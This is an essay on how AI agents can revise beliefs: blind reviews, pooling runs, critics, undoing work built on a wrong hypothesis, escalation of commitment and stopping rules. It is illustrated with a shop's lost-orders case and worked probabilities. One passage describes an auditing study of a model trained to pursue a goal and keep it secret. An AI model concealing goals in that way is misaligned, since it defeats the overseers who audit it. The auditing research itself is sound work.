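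## Getting a fresh review and undoing work built on a wrong hypothesis

A second reader can catch likelihoods that an agent has biased towards its preferred hypothesis, but is less likely to notice them if the reader already knows which hypothesis the agent prefers.

### How knowing the theory spoils a review

Police teams sometimes ask a crime analyst for a fresh view of a case, but the analyst often already knows which theory the team prefers. *Effects of prior interpretation on situation assessment in crime analysis* (Kerstholt and Eikelboom, 2007) tested whether this knowledge affects the analyst's assessment. The researchers gave 38 professional analysts two realistic cases, one about possible sex trafficking and one about a missing young woman. Half the analysts first read an interpretation like one an investigating team might write. The researchers deliberately chose interpretations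 that were plausible but not the most likely. In the missing woman's case, it was that her father was involved.

Analysts who had read this were more likely to name the father's involvement as the best explanation and to recommend investigating it. Analysts with an average of seven years' experience did no better than those with seven months. The swayed analysts listed as many possible explanations as the others, so counting alternatives would not have revealed the bias. Kerstholt and Eikelboom advise teams to keep their theory from the analyst until the analysis is complete.

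Giving some weight to the team's view can be reasonable, since the team may know the case well. The trouble starts when the team then counts the analyst's agreement as an independent opinion. Suppose the shop's agent gives the release a probability of 0.6 and asks a reviewer which of the three causes is responsible. The reviewer is right 70 per cent of the time, and its errors fall evenly on the two wrong causes and have nothing to do with the agent's errors. If the reviewer names the release, Bayes' rule gives:

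(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.88

Now suppose the reviewer knows the agent's theory and repeats it half the time. The reviewer will blame the release in 85 per cent of cases where the release is at fault and in 57.5 per cent of cases where it isn't, so agreement should raise the probability that the release is at fault only to 0.69. An agent that moves to 0.88 has revised too far. If the reviewer disagrees, the probability should fall to 0.35 whether or not the reviewer knew the theory, but a reviewer who knows it will disagree half as often.

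### What the reviewer sees, and when

Forensic laboratories have worked on this problem for years. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, notes that fingerprint experts learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40 per cent of the time, although their job is only to compare two prints. A laboratory can keep that information from them, but they need the suspect's print for the comparison, and seeing it may lead them to find matching details in a smudged print from the crime scene.

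Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, propose linear sequential unmasking for information that is both necessary and biasing. Before seeing the suspect's print, the examiner studies the crime-scene print, records what it shows and states a level of confidence in each judgment. An older version let the examiner make any later change to the first analysis, provided they documented it. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggest limits, such as a maximum number of changes, or a blind review by another examiner before anyone revises a high-confidence judgment.

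They argue for these limits without testing them. One of their options, a ban on changing confident judgments, would work badly for an agent, because a reviewer that had confidently misread a log could never correct itself. Asking for another blind reading gives some protection against bias and still lets the reviewer correct the mistake.

The procedure is easy to impose on an agent, because a new session knows only what the model learned in training and what the scaffold gives it. For the shop, the order could be:

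| Material | When the reviewer sees it |
|---|---|
| A neutral question: "Why is the shop losing orders?" | At the start |
| Original logs, messages and test results, with the searches that produced them | At the start |
| How often each kind of cause was to blame in the past | After it has set its likelihoods |
| The first agent's hypotheses, probabilities and reasons | After it has saved its own ranking |
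| The user's guess, and the hours already spent on a repair | After it has saved its own ranking, if at all |

Past frequencies belong in the priors, but they should not influence the likelihoods. The chance of seeing an early start if the release is at fault doesn't depend on how often releases are at fault.

The review then takes five steps:

1. A program copies the original observations from the trace. It leaves out the agent's interpretations, including file titles such as "release bug".
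2. A new session lists its own hypotheses, with an entry for an unknown cause, and sets a likelihood for each observation under each hypothesis.
3. It adds the priors, calculates a ranking, and saves the ranking together with the check it would run next.
4. The scaffold reveals the first agent's table, and the new session compares the two entry by entry. If only one table contains a certain hypothesis, both sessions score it.
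5. The agent runs a check on the entry that accounts for most of the disagreement.

Suppose the first agent gave the early start a likelihood of 0.4 under the release hypothesis, and the new session gives it 0.1. They disagree about whether the clocks are reliable, which the payment partner's records can settle. Without the separate tables, they might have argued about the release in general, and the outcome might have depended on which text was more persuasive.

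### Evidence gathered under the old theory

The first agent's choices about where to look still affect a reviewer who sees its evidence without its conclusions. If the agent examined only orders placed after the release, the reviewer will receive hundreds of lost orders that all date from after the release, and may well blame the release too. In many runs of Choi and colleagues' delegation task, a newcomer reading the agent's accurate tally would also have preferred the worse partner.

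Dror describes a similar process in the justice system, where the parts of a case are supposed to be independent but bias one another. Several pieces of evidence can then seem to corroborate a theory that influenced all of them.

Christopher Meiklejohn, a systems researcher who had an autonomous AI program do research for him, offers a useful test for checks in *Science at LLM Speed* (2026). He asks what information a check adds, what unfavourable answer it could return, and which precise claim that answer would reject. A reviewer that only rereads the material the first agent selected can correct a misreading, but it adds no information about orders from before the release.

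The reviewer therefore needs the list of searches as well as their results. It can then see that nobody looked at earlier orders and can treat the pattern of dates as a product of the search. It also needs access to the original sources and a small budget to gather its own evidence before it sees the first agent's ranking. If the trace is too long for the reviewer's context window, it is safer to select parts of it by a fixed rule, such as taking every tenth tool result, or through a search that the reviewer controls, than to let the agent under review choose.

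### Pooling independent runs

Another way to get fresh opinions is to have several agents investigate the question separately and then combine their findings. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a 2025 test of this on a language model trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. An investigating agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. Working alone under realistic conditions, the agent discovered the goal 13 per cent of the time, and it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

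Some of that gain would come from extra attempts even if no agent fixated on a hypothesis. Four independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, include at least one success 43 per cent of the time. Comparing separate runs with a single agent given the same total budget would test whether they help with lock-in specifically. Anthropic's researchers also developed the agent on the same hidden-goal task they used to test it, which may have raised both figures.

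Each run succeeds so rarely that a majority vote would usually discard the right answer. The chance that more than half of ten independent runs find the hidden goal is less than one in a thousand. The agent combining the runs therefore has to treat each answer as a hypothesis and look at the evidence for it.

An agent can also change its hypothesis within a single run. Anthropic published a summary of one run of about 780 turns. At turn 30, the agent blamed a model's odd behaviour on a commercial bias from its training. By turn 132, it instead blamed documents about a fictional research study. It then found the same kind of behaviour in fields such as beekeeping, which the study could not explain, so it broadened this second theory. At turn 779, it concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the model had learned from fabricated material on many subjects.

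*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) partly answers whether separate runs differ enough to be worth pooling. In the study, AI agents analysed three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis, for example that football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. The agents used four language models and chose how to clean the data and which statistical methods to use. Another model audited all 4,946 runs for serious errors and passed 3,303. Even among these, agents with the same data and hypothesis often reached opposite conclusions.

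The researchers also varied the instructions. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but telling them to look for analyses that supported it made a large difference. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the instruction that most strongly encouraged a search for support than with the most sceptical one. The audit rejected over half the runs with the two support-seeking instructions, compared with just over a fifth of the others, but the instructions still shifted the conclusions of the runs that passed.

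These agents were less influenced by a suggested belief than Kerstholt and Eikelboom's analysts, perhaps because a fixed statistical question leaves less room for interpretation than a missing-person case. The wording of a reviewer's task may matter more than a hint about the answer. For example, "Find the evidence that the release caused this" is a worse instruction than a neutral question with a remark about the release. Because the results varied so widely, an agent should also report all its runs, since a few dozen attempts will usually include one that supports its preferred hypothesis.

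### Assigning a critic

A critic works inside the investigation and checks what the other agents report. In Slack's system for investigating security alerts, a Director agent asks questions, Expert agents gather evidence, and a Critic scores each finding. Slack's *Streamlining security investigations with agents* calls the relationship between the Critic and the Experts "weakly adversarial".

In Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, the Critic can look up the exact query behind a finding, the data it returned and the tools the Expert had available. In one case, the Critic noticed that an Expert had missed a process by searching with the wrong field name. Of 170,000 findings, the Critic rated 63 per cent as trustworthy or highly plausible and 26 per cent as speculative or misguided. These ratings suggest that a critic with access to the original data will object to many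 findings, but Slack does not report how often the ratings were correct.

Slack's engineers recognise that sharing too much between agents encourages confirmation bias, and they do not pass any agent's message history on to the next round. But every agent, including the Critic, reads the Director's journal, which can contain its working hypotheses. In the example Slack published, the Director recorded a preliminary verdict of "false positive" at 09:35:15. It wrote its question for one of the Experts 36 seconds later, and by 09:40:47 it had noted that all four Experts agreed. The verdict was right, but because the Experts could read it in advance, their agreement supports it less than four separate opinions would have.

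The Critic also assembles a timeline and removes findings that contradict the broader story. This works well against invented facts, which seldom fit with everything else, but it could also remove a true fact that doesn't fit because the story is wrong. If the timeline were built around last week's release, for example, the Critic would likely delete the losses from the week before. A safer rule would be to keep any contradictory finding that has a solid source and list it as unexplained.

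Dutch police introduced human critics after a notorious wrongful conviction. Groenendaal and Helsloot (2015) interviewed 60 members of major investigation teams, who liked the system but said the appointed devil's advocates generally confirmed the team's existing direction. The critic's task may matter, since asking O'Brien's students why their suspect might be innocent reduced their bias, but asking them to name two more suspects did not. A checklist may also help. When Jones and colleagues (2008) had 12 British officers review a closed murder investigation, those who used a list of 31 investigative activities wrote reviews of 37 per cent higher quality, but took about a third longer.

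A critic also has to keep its objection unless the other side replies with new evidence. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment in which AI auditors reviewed borderline cases, such as a model that passed its overall launch test but did poorly for one group of customers. The auditors often noticed the gap in the evidence at once, then moved to a qualified approval after the audited party explained itself. If the scaffold saves the critic's first verdict, a later reader can compare it with the final one and check whether any new evidence arrived in between.

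### When reviewers share the same error

The main objection to all these arrangements is that copies of one model may make the same mistake for the same reason. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer that repeated the agent's theory half the time raised the theory's probability from 0.6 to 0.69. A copy that always makes the agent's error would leave it at 0.6, and so would ten copies. They would all arrive at the theory from the same first observation, even if nobody told them about it.

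*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) cites research by Mehta on repeated runs of the same agent. Mehta found that runs diverge mostly at early decision points, and that agreement between runs can preserve a "silent semantic failure", in which a run finishes normally but its result is wrong. If every run makes the same early mistake, later steps may not reveal it.

The newer study looks for such agreement inside the model. It runs the same task several times and measures how similar the model's internal states are at a given step. High similarity means the runs have converged, and stopping some of them might then save money. But runs can converge because they share an error or because they have seen the same clear evidence, so the study recommends stopping runs only after a separate verifier has checked the answer.

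A reviewer from another model family should share fewer of these errors. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, different models given the same instructions reached noticeably different conclusions on two of the three datasets. A second family can therefore expose a disagreement, although the disagreement doesn't show which model is right. Different families also learn from much of the same text, and Meiklejohn warns that they can share blind spots and favor the same fluent explanation.

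*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) offers some evidence that different model families share failures. It examines 9,374 attempts by 19 coding agents, built on 14 language models, at the same 500 programming tasks. None of the agents solved certain tasks that count as easy. Shared blind spots would explain this, but so would faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

An owner can measure the overlap by giving both models past incidents with known causes and counting how often they choose the same wrong cause. If they nearly always do, the second model adds little. Letting the models discuss an incident before each has answered separately is likely to increase the overlap, and paired models have also deepened their commitment to a failing course of action together. A check that doesn't depend on any model's judgment avoids the problem. For example, the payment partner's records can confirm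 the dates in the order log, regardless of how many models blamed the clocks.

### Finding what rested on the hypothesis

Suppose the records confirm the dates, which rules out the release. By now the agent has written claims, plans and drafts that assume the release was the cause, and crossing out one line in its notes leaves them all in place.

In the 1970s, computer scientists worked on how to undo conclusions built on a wrong hypothesis. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) cites Stallman and Sussman (1977) and the truth-maintenance system that Doyle described in 1979. A truth-maintenance system stores each belief with its justifications, meaning the observations or other beliefs that support it. When a belief is withdrawn, the system follows the links to everything that depended on it, withdraws whatever has no other support, and keeps the rest.

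| Item in the agent's notes | What it rests on | Once the release is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Losses began before the release | Order log | Keep |
| A new checkout function drops orders | Release hypothesis | Withdraw |
| Repair for that function | Claim about the function | Stop |
| The payment partner's change is a side effect | Release hypothesis | Withdraw, and reread the partner's message |
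| Checkout slows down at noon | Release hypothesis and server measurements | Keep, because the measurements still support it |

Beliefs can also support each other in a circle. Before the comparison, the agent may have dismissed the timestamps as wrong because it believed the release caused the losses, and blamed the release because the timestamps were the only evidence against it. A program that only checks whether each belief has some support would keep both, so it has to trace the support back to an observation.

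This kind of record treats a belief as either held or withdrawn, but the agent assigns probabilities to its beliefs. When the early start first lowered the probability of the release hypothesis from 0.6 to 0.23, the claims that depended on it became doubtful but not false, so deleting them would have been an overcorrection. The agent could have marked them "depends on release, now 0.23", paused the repair, and restored the work if the hypothesis became likely again.

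Actions the agent took outside its notes need to be handled separately, because editing the notes doesn't undo them. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) names the danger in its title. If the shop's agent installs half its repair and then erases all mention of it from its notes, a later session may find the altered checkout code and mistake it for a clue. The notes should record the withdrawn hypothesis, the actions taken because of it, and whether anyone has reversed them.

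### Blocking commitments and reversing them

DeepRewind applies the idea to agents that search the web and write research reports. It stores the agent's sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, plans and drafts as a network, with links such as "supports", "contradicts" and "depends on". Unlike the older systems, it also tries to predict which conclusions will be hard to undo. Before the agent accepts one, a language model estimates how far the conclusion would narrow the rival hypotheses, how much contrary information it would suppress and how much work a reversal would take. Each estimate is a number between 0 and 1, and in the experiments DeepRewind averaged the three:

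irreversibility = (narrowing + information loss + recovery cost) / 3

It then multiplies the result by one minus the estimated chance that later research will expose a contradiction. In one of its modes, it accepts the conclusion only if this product is below a threshold. Suppose the shop's agent is ready to settle on the release, and the three estimates are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.7. If the chance of exposing a contradiction is 0.4, the product is 0.42, and a threshold of 0.35 blocks the conclusion. If the agent is about to compare the log with the partner's records, the chance might be 0.8, which lowers the product to 0.14 and lets the agent proceed. A locked-in agent will not look for contradictions, so a model that overestimates the chance of finding one could approve the very conclusions that need blocking.

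For each conclusion it accepts, DeepRewind records what kind of evidence would overturn it. If such evidence arrives and support drops far enough, DeepRewind withdraws the conclusion, marks the plans and drafts that depend on it as stale or retracted, and keeps findings that have independent support. It does this by fixed rules, without further calls to a language model.

Abaskohi and colleagues compared DeepRewind with Open Deep Research, the agent they built it on, using two sets of 100 research tasks and four language models. DeepRewind raised the share of expected findings that appeared in the reports by an average of 3.6 percentage points. With GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested, the share rose from 36.5 to 40.3 per cent on one set. DeepRewind increased running time by 14 per cent.

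The researchers also used GPT-4o to test the effect of a poor starting belief. They ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility and started the agent with either the most or the least plausible one.

| GPT-4o's starting belief | Accepted conclusions later overturned, ordinary agent | Same, with DeepRewind | Expected findings reported on one task set, ordinary agent | Same, with DeepRewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
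| Most plausible | 24.0% | 8.5% | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| Least plausible | 46.4% | 20.2% | 12.9% | 17.9% |

A bad start cost the ordinary agent 4.6 percentage points of its findings and cost DeepRewind 2.6, so the system roughly halved the damage.

The fall in overturned conclusions is harder to interpret, because an agent will have fewer conclusions overturned if it accepts only its safest ones or stops looking for contrary evidence. The reports also improved, which makes it less likely that either explanation accounts for the whole fall. Abaskohi and colleagues had no correct answers to check the model's estimates of reversibility against, and they chose the best of a small number of settings. Errors in the network matter too, because if a link is missing, a draft stays in place after the claim it was based on is overturned.

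### A rejected rule that came back

*The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) shows how a rejected assumption can survive without such links. Meiklejohn wanted software that could recognise songs by the band Goose during live concerts, and he let an AI program plan, run and interpret the experiments by itself. In one detour, the program tried to detect where the band had begun to improvise. When it lacked the real boundaries, it treated the first and last 90 seconds of each track as composed music and everything between them as improvisation. Meiklejohn stopped the work after an audit on separate recordings showed that the detector kept mistaking composed passages for improvisation.

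The second attempt began with a written method that rejected the 90-second rule and required boundaries specific to each song. But the first code the program wrote used 90 seconds again. Later analyses reused measurements based on that rule, and the error spread into figures, two draft blog posts and listening exercises that Meiklejohn had sent to friends. The files from the first attempt were still in the project folder when the second began, and Meiklejohn thinks the rule came from them.

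He had the program delete the first attempt's files, and later abandoned the second attempt too. An inventory then found 1,120 files of measurements from the abandoned work in a shared store outside the project folder. A later attempt had already used 131 of them to calculate a cutoff. Removing them barely changed the result. But the program had kept no record of where each file came from, so nobody could have known that before finding them.

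This is one person's account of one project, without a comparison, but the fault is easy to recognise. The program had changed its stated belief but not the code built on the old one. A reviewer who read only the written method would have approved the second attempt, so reviewers also need to see the code and the data it loads. Meiklejohn concludes that generated files should record where they came from, that a purge should check for anything left that was derived from the deleted material, and that a run should stop when its code contradicts its method. For the 90-second rule, a few lines of software could have done that last check by comparing the boundaries in use with the ones the method required.

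## Deciding when to abandon a line of work

When a check rules out a hypothesis, an agent should stop the work that depends on it. More often, the evidence only makes the hypothesis less likely, and the agent has to decide separately whether to continue. That decision depends on the probability of the hypothesis, the amount of work left, and the other uses for the agent's time. Even if the shop's agent gives the release hypothesis a probability of 0.6, it may be right to set it aside once it has run out of informative checks. Continuing merely because of the work already done would be escalation of commitment, which the agent should avoid.

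### Staw's investment experiment

Most research on escalation goes back to an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976. About 240 participants imagined working for a company with falling income. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, and others read that somebody else had chosen. They then learned how both divisions had performed over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. People gave a failing division far more if they had made the first choice themselves. As Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers explain in the Economics and Business Review (2021), this is irrational because the best use of the $20 million doesn't depend on who spent the first $10 million.

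Sleesman and colleagues (2012) conducted a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate their commitment more when they have already spent more money or time.

People responsible for the first choice may reinvest more simply because they prefer that option, rather than because they want to justify having chosen it. Those who chose a division usually prefer it, whereas a group that inherited the choice includes some people who would have picked the other one. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people who had inherited a course of action but preferred it reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it. If an agent persists for the same reason, the remedy is to correct its estimate of the project's chances, not to tell it to ignore past spending.

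Staw's result has also been hard to reproduce. When Białek and colleagues repeated the experiment with 365 people, participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. Unlike Staw, however, they did not ask the responsible participants to justify their decision. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings.

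Past investment can even make people less likely to favour a project. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same people favoured projects they had already paid for when answering questions about imaginary situations, but did the reverse in a behavioural task. An agent mostly invests effort, and the evidence for a sunk-cost effect is weaker still for effort. Bogdanov (2026) describes a series of direct replications that failed to reproduce an apparent sunk-cost effect for mental work.

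### How Denver changed course

The automated baggage system at Denver's new airport is a well-known example of a failing project that its owners eventually brought under control. It was meant to distribute all baggage automatically. *Denver Airport Baggage Handling System*, by Pyster and Davidz, identifies it as a key cause of the airport's cost and schedule problems. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late, and the delay cost $500 million.

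Montealegre and Keil (2000), in *De-escalating information technology projects*, studied the project over time and divided the change of course into four phases. People first recognised a problem, then re-examined what they were doing, searched for an alternative, and finally abandoned the original course. By this account, the shop's agent has completed only the first phase when it writes "evidence now favours the disk". If it never looks for another line of work, it may continue the repair only because its notes contain no other plan.

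Abandoning a line of work can also leave part of it in use. *The Baggage System at Denver* describes United Airlines' plan to make the system usable by drastically reducing its complexity and performance. The article advises other airports to install backup systems from the start, which would give them something to switch to.

The four phases come from a single project that changed course. Projects that never recovered may also have gone through the first two or three, so the study can't show which phases made the difference. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* applies the same framework more widely and draws on more than 40 cases of escalation in computing projects.

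### Tests on a language model

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted Staw's task for OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025. They ran 6,500 trials in four studies.

| The model's role | Trials | Main result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Investor deciding alone | 2,000 | After poor results, it gave the original division $4.65 million of $20 million if it had made the first choice, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had |
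| Adviser to an executive | 2,000 | It never supported a plan to put more money into a failing division |
| One of two models deciding after discussion | 500 | Escalation in 46.2% of runs when one model decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals |
| Executive with a personal stake | 2,000 | It gave the failing division an average of 68.95% of $50 million |

When o4-mini decided alone, it gave the original division over $14 million after good results and about $5 million after bad ones. It gave slightly less when it had made the first choice itself, the reverse of what Staw found. But Barkett and colleagues also told the model in that condition that its job depended on sound judgment, which could have made it more careful. The model might also have learned the recommended answer in training, since Staw's experiment is famous.

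The adviser study is harder to interpret. In some trials, the executive proposed moving money out of a division that was doing well. Barkett and colleagues say the model supported this plan 85.8 per cent of the time, but they count the same answers as support for escalation, which would mean leaving the money where it was. Only the zero in the table makes sense on either reading.

In the paired study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about what to do after a poor investment. Barkett and colleagues conclude that discussion between equals may amplify bias. However, the escalation rates in their table, 46.2 and 99.2 per cent, are identical to the average shares of the money that went to one division, Consumer Products. The researchers may have counted any run that favoured Consumer Products as escalation. If so, pairs of equals may have favoured that division regardless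 of which one they had funded first. Experiments by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raise the same doubt about apparent escalation in people.

The shares may also be wrong. The table puts the average share for Consumer Products at 48.7 per cent across all 500 runs. But if 251 of those runs gave it an average of 99.2 per cent, the overall average would be at least 49.8 per cent, even if the other runs gave it nothing. Combining the averages reported for the two groups gives 72.8 per cent. Someone may have copied the escalation rates into the wrong column. Until the researchers clarify this, the study is weak evidence that models talk each other into escalation.

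In the last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a division for over twenty years. The division was declining while a competing one grew. The executive was also going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay and owned stock options tied to the declining division. In 97.45 per cent of trials, the model gave the declining division at least 60 per cent of the money. But someone with those options could gain by supporting the division regardless of any past investment in it. The study did not include a comparison with a newly hired executive who held the same options, which would have separated self-interest from the effect of past investment.

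The clearest result is therefore that o4-mini did not escalate when deciding alone, though this may not apply to other models. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of them.

Barkett and colleagues' result also may not apply to long investigations, because they asked for one or two decisions about an imaginary company, whereas the shop's agent has hours of its own code and reasoning in front of it. A model that keeps answers it recognises as its own, as Gemma did, might also stick with a half-finished repair it recognises as its own. An experimenter could test this by giving agents identical half-finished repairs and varying only what the agents are told about who wrote them and how long that took.

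### Setting conditions before starting

An agent can decide what would make it stop before it starts, when it has no work to defend. For the repair, it might write, "Review this if the probability of the release hypothesis falls below 0.3, or if 20 hours pass without reproducing a lost order on a test server." The second condition is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's own probabilities, which may be biased. The scaffold can count the hours and pause the work when either condition is met.

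Meeting a condition for abandoning a line of work should lead to a review, because the agent set its thresholds when it knew least about the problem. For example, it might have discovered after 19 hours that the test server lacked the new software, so its failure to reproduce a lost order there means little. The agent can then extend the limit, but it should record the old limit, the new one and the reason, so that in a later session it can see if it has extended the same limit four times.

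### Two hundred hours already spent

Suppose the shop's agent has put 200 hours into its repair. Finishing would take another 40 hours and have a 20% chance of stopping the losses. Replacing the disk and restoring the damaged records instead would take 60 hours and have a 60% chance.

| | Finish the repair | Replace the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Hours already spent | 200 | 0 |
| Hours still needed | 40 | 60 |
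| Chance of success | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Hours needed ÷ chance of success | 200 | 100 |

Let V be the value of stopping the losses, measured in hours of the agent's work. The expected net value of each option is then:

finish the repair: 0.2 × V − 40

replace the disk: 0.6 × V − 60

Replacing the disk is better than the other option whenever V is more than 50, but it is worth doing only if V is more than 100. So the agent should switch to replacing the disk if V is more than 100, and otherwise do neither. Neither formula includes the 200 hours.

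The repair needs only 40 more hours because of the 200 already spent, and the 0.2 should already reflect the fact that the problem is still unsolved after that work. Counting those 200 hours again, as a reason to continue or to give up, would be a mistake.

The agent could also try both, one after the other. If it starts with the disk, it has a 0.4 chance of needing the repair as well, so it expects to work 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 76 hours. Starting with the repair would take 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 88 hours on average. If fewer than 20 hours of the repair remained, the agent would do better to finish the repair first, even though it thought the repair would probably fail.

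If the disk replacement fails, the agent should recalculate before it returns to the repair. Suppose the 0.2 and 0.6 are the probabilities that the repair and the disk replacement, respectively, address the right cause, and that either fix is certain to work if it does. Ruling out the disk would then raise the repair's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5, so the unfinished code is worth keeping.

The owner may also have reasons for the work that the calculation leaves out. Nicholas Berente and colleagues reviewed hundreds of papers on long-term projects and found that people justify them by four standards, which are economic return, innovation, engineering and the organisation's rules. In Mendoza College of Business' *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational*, Berente argues that escalation is "perfectly rational by some logics". The new checkout code might be worth finishing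 because it is faster, even if it never recovers an order. But the agent should ask the owner whether such a benefit matters, since it could otherwise invent one to defend the repair.

The estimates can also be biased. People who have already put money into a project tend to rate its chance of success more highly than others do. An agent can check its estimates by comparing its earlier forecasts with what happened. If it wrote "about 40 hours left" at hour 120 and again at hour 160, nobody should rely on the same figure at hour 200.

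### Letting someone else decide

Organisations can let someone who did not start a project decide whether to abandon it. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this advice in a working organisation and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*). They found no support for another recommendation, to reduce the risks to people whose projects fail.

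An agent can hand the decision to a fresh session, along with the remaining costs, the chances of success and the findings behind them. The findings should include failures, because 50 unsuccessful attempts to reproduce the fault are evidence about the release. Barkett and colleagues' first study gives little reason to expect a large benefit from this handover with o4-mini, which behaved similarly whether or not it had made the first choice. A fresh session may help more by making its own estimates of the 0.2 chance of success and the 40 hours.

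Telling the agent that someone will hold it accountable for its decision is a less promising remedy. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed attempt to reproduce the best-known experiment on accountability and escalation.

### When the evidence is strong enough

The shop's agent can start investigating the disk on fairly weak evidence, because it is only deciding where to spend its next hours. It needs stronger evidence before it permanently deletes the repair or tells the owner that the release didn't cause the problem. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for such decisions in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test.

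The agent starts at 1 and multiplies in the likelihood ratio of each new finding, here for the disk over the release. It accepts the disk hypothesis if the product reaches an upper threshold, accepts the release hypothesis if the product falls to a lower one, and otherwise looks for another finding:

upper threshold = (1 − β) / α

lower threshold = β / (1 − α)

Here α is the tolerated chance of blaming the disk when the release is at fault, and β is the tolerated chance of blaming the release when the disk is at fault. If both are 5 per cent, the upper threshold is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and the lower one is 1/19, so the agent needs evidence of 19 to 1 in favour of either hypothesis to accept it.

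The threshold works because any series of findings that brings the product to 19 is at least 19 times as probable if the disk is failing as it is if the release is at fault. Even if the test always accepted the disk hypothesis when it was true, it would accept it in at most one in 19 cases where the release was at fault, or about 5.3 per cent. This limit holds however often the agent checks the product. With an ordinary significance test designed for a fixed amount of data, checking after every finding would produce extra false alarms.

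The early losses favour the disk by only 5 to 1, so the agent continues. A second, independent finding that favours the disk by 4 to 1 brings the combined ratio to 20 to 1, and the agent can stop. If each finding favoured the disk by only 1.5 to 1, the agent would need eight of them to stop.

Wald's threshold doesn't account for prior odds. The shop's agent began with odds of 2 to 1 for the release, so evidence of 19 to 1 for the disk gives odds of 9.5 to 1 in its favor, or a probability of about 0.90 if those are the only two possibilities. To reach 0.95, the agent would need evidence of 38 to 1.

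One error can also be more harmful than the other. Suppose that wrongly deleting the repair would be disastrous, and wrongly keeping it would waste a little storage. The agent might set α at 1 per cent and β at 10 per cent. It would then need evidence of 90 to 1 to delete the repair, but only about 10 to 1 to decide that the release was to blame.

The test can't correct a biased reading of the evidence. When the agent doubted the order log, it chose a likelihood of 0.4, which makes the early losses count for only 1.25 to 1. The test also compares only two hypotheses, so the agent may eventually accept the disk or the release as the cause even if the payment partner is to blame.

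### The cost of switching

Some setbacks are normal even in work that will succeed. Suppose the agent switches to the disk, and after ten hours the first restored records fail to load. This happens in half of the restorations that eventually work and in 80 per cent of those that don't. Bayes' rule lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to:

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.48

The remaining work has also fallen, from 60 hours to 50. Dividing 50 by the chance of success gives about 103, almost the same as before the setback and still far better than the repair's 200. An agent that always gave up at this point would abandon half of the restorations that would have worked.

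Switching repeatedly also wastes time because a long-running agent has to reread its notes and rebuild its understanding whenever it returns to a task. If this takes an hour and the agent alternates between the disk and the repair every four hours, it would finish replacing the disk after about 120 hours, instead of 60 if it worked only on the disk.

The agent should therefore include the restart time in its comparison and switch only if the alternative is still better. After a switch, it should go back only if it gets new evidence or finds a mistake in its earlier calculation. When switching takes almost no time or effort, it can switch more freely. In Choi and colleagues' delegation task, for example, an agent could try the neglected partner again by using just one arithmetic question.

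Good notes make it easier to return to abandoned work. When the shop's agent sets the repair aside, it can record which parts work, how many hours remain, the current probability of the release, and which finding would justify reopening it.

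## Changing the model or the procedure around it

Rival hypotheses, blind reviews and stopping conditions help only if the agent uses them. A developer can train the model to revise its beliefs well, instruct it to do so, or build these steps into the scaffold so the agent can't skip them.

A model that had learned to weigh evidence would do so in every task, including those for which nobody has written a procedure. But training needs many practice tasks in which the developer knows what the evidence supports, and the model may learn something narrower than the developer intended. Instructions are easy to write and change, but an agent can ignore them or follow them only superficially. A scaffold can block a step that breaks its rules, and it leaves a record, but it can enforce only what a program can check. Rules written for a weak model may also limit a stronger one.

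### What capable models can do unaided

The newest models may need little of this help. Linus Filbry, Luckeciano Melo and Yarin Gal tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* with two games. In one, 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. This game has no agreed set of likelihoods, so the researchers asked the model how likely each answer would be for each animal, then checked whether its overall probabilities followed from those figures.

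ProteinWorld is an invented branch of science with made-up proteins, so the model cannot have learned the answers in training. The researchers give the model eight kinds of protein, the prior probability of each, and the exact distribution of results for each protein in each of six possible experiments. In each of six rounds, the model chooses an experiment, reads the result and states a new probability for each protein.

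Models that had to answer without reasoning first did badly at both games. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal Bayesian reasoner did. In one ProteinWorld case, Gemma 4 31B gave the two remaining candidates probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36, when the correct figures were 0.97 and 0.03. With reasoning switched on, the same model got them exactly right. Reasoning models stayed close to the exact posterior throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma's answers in 20 Questions stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

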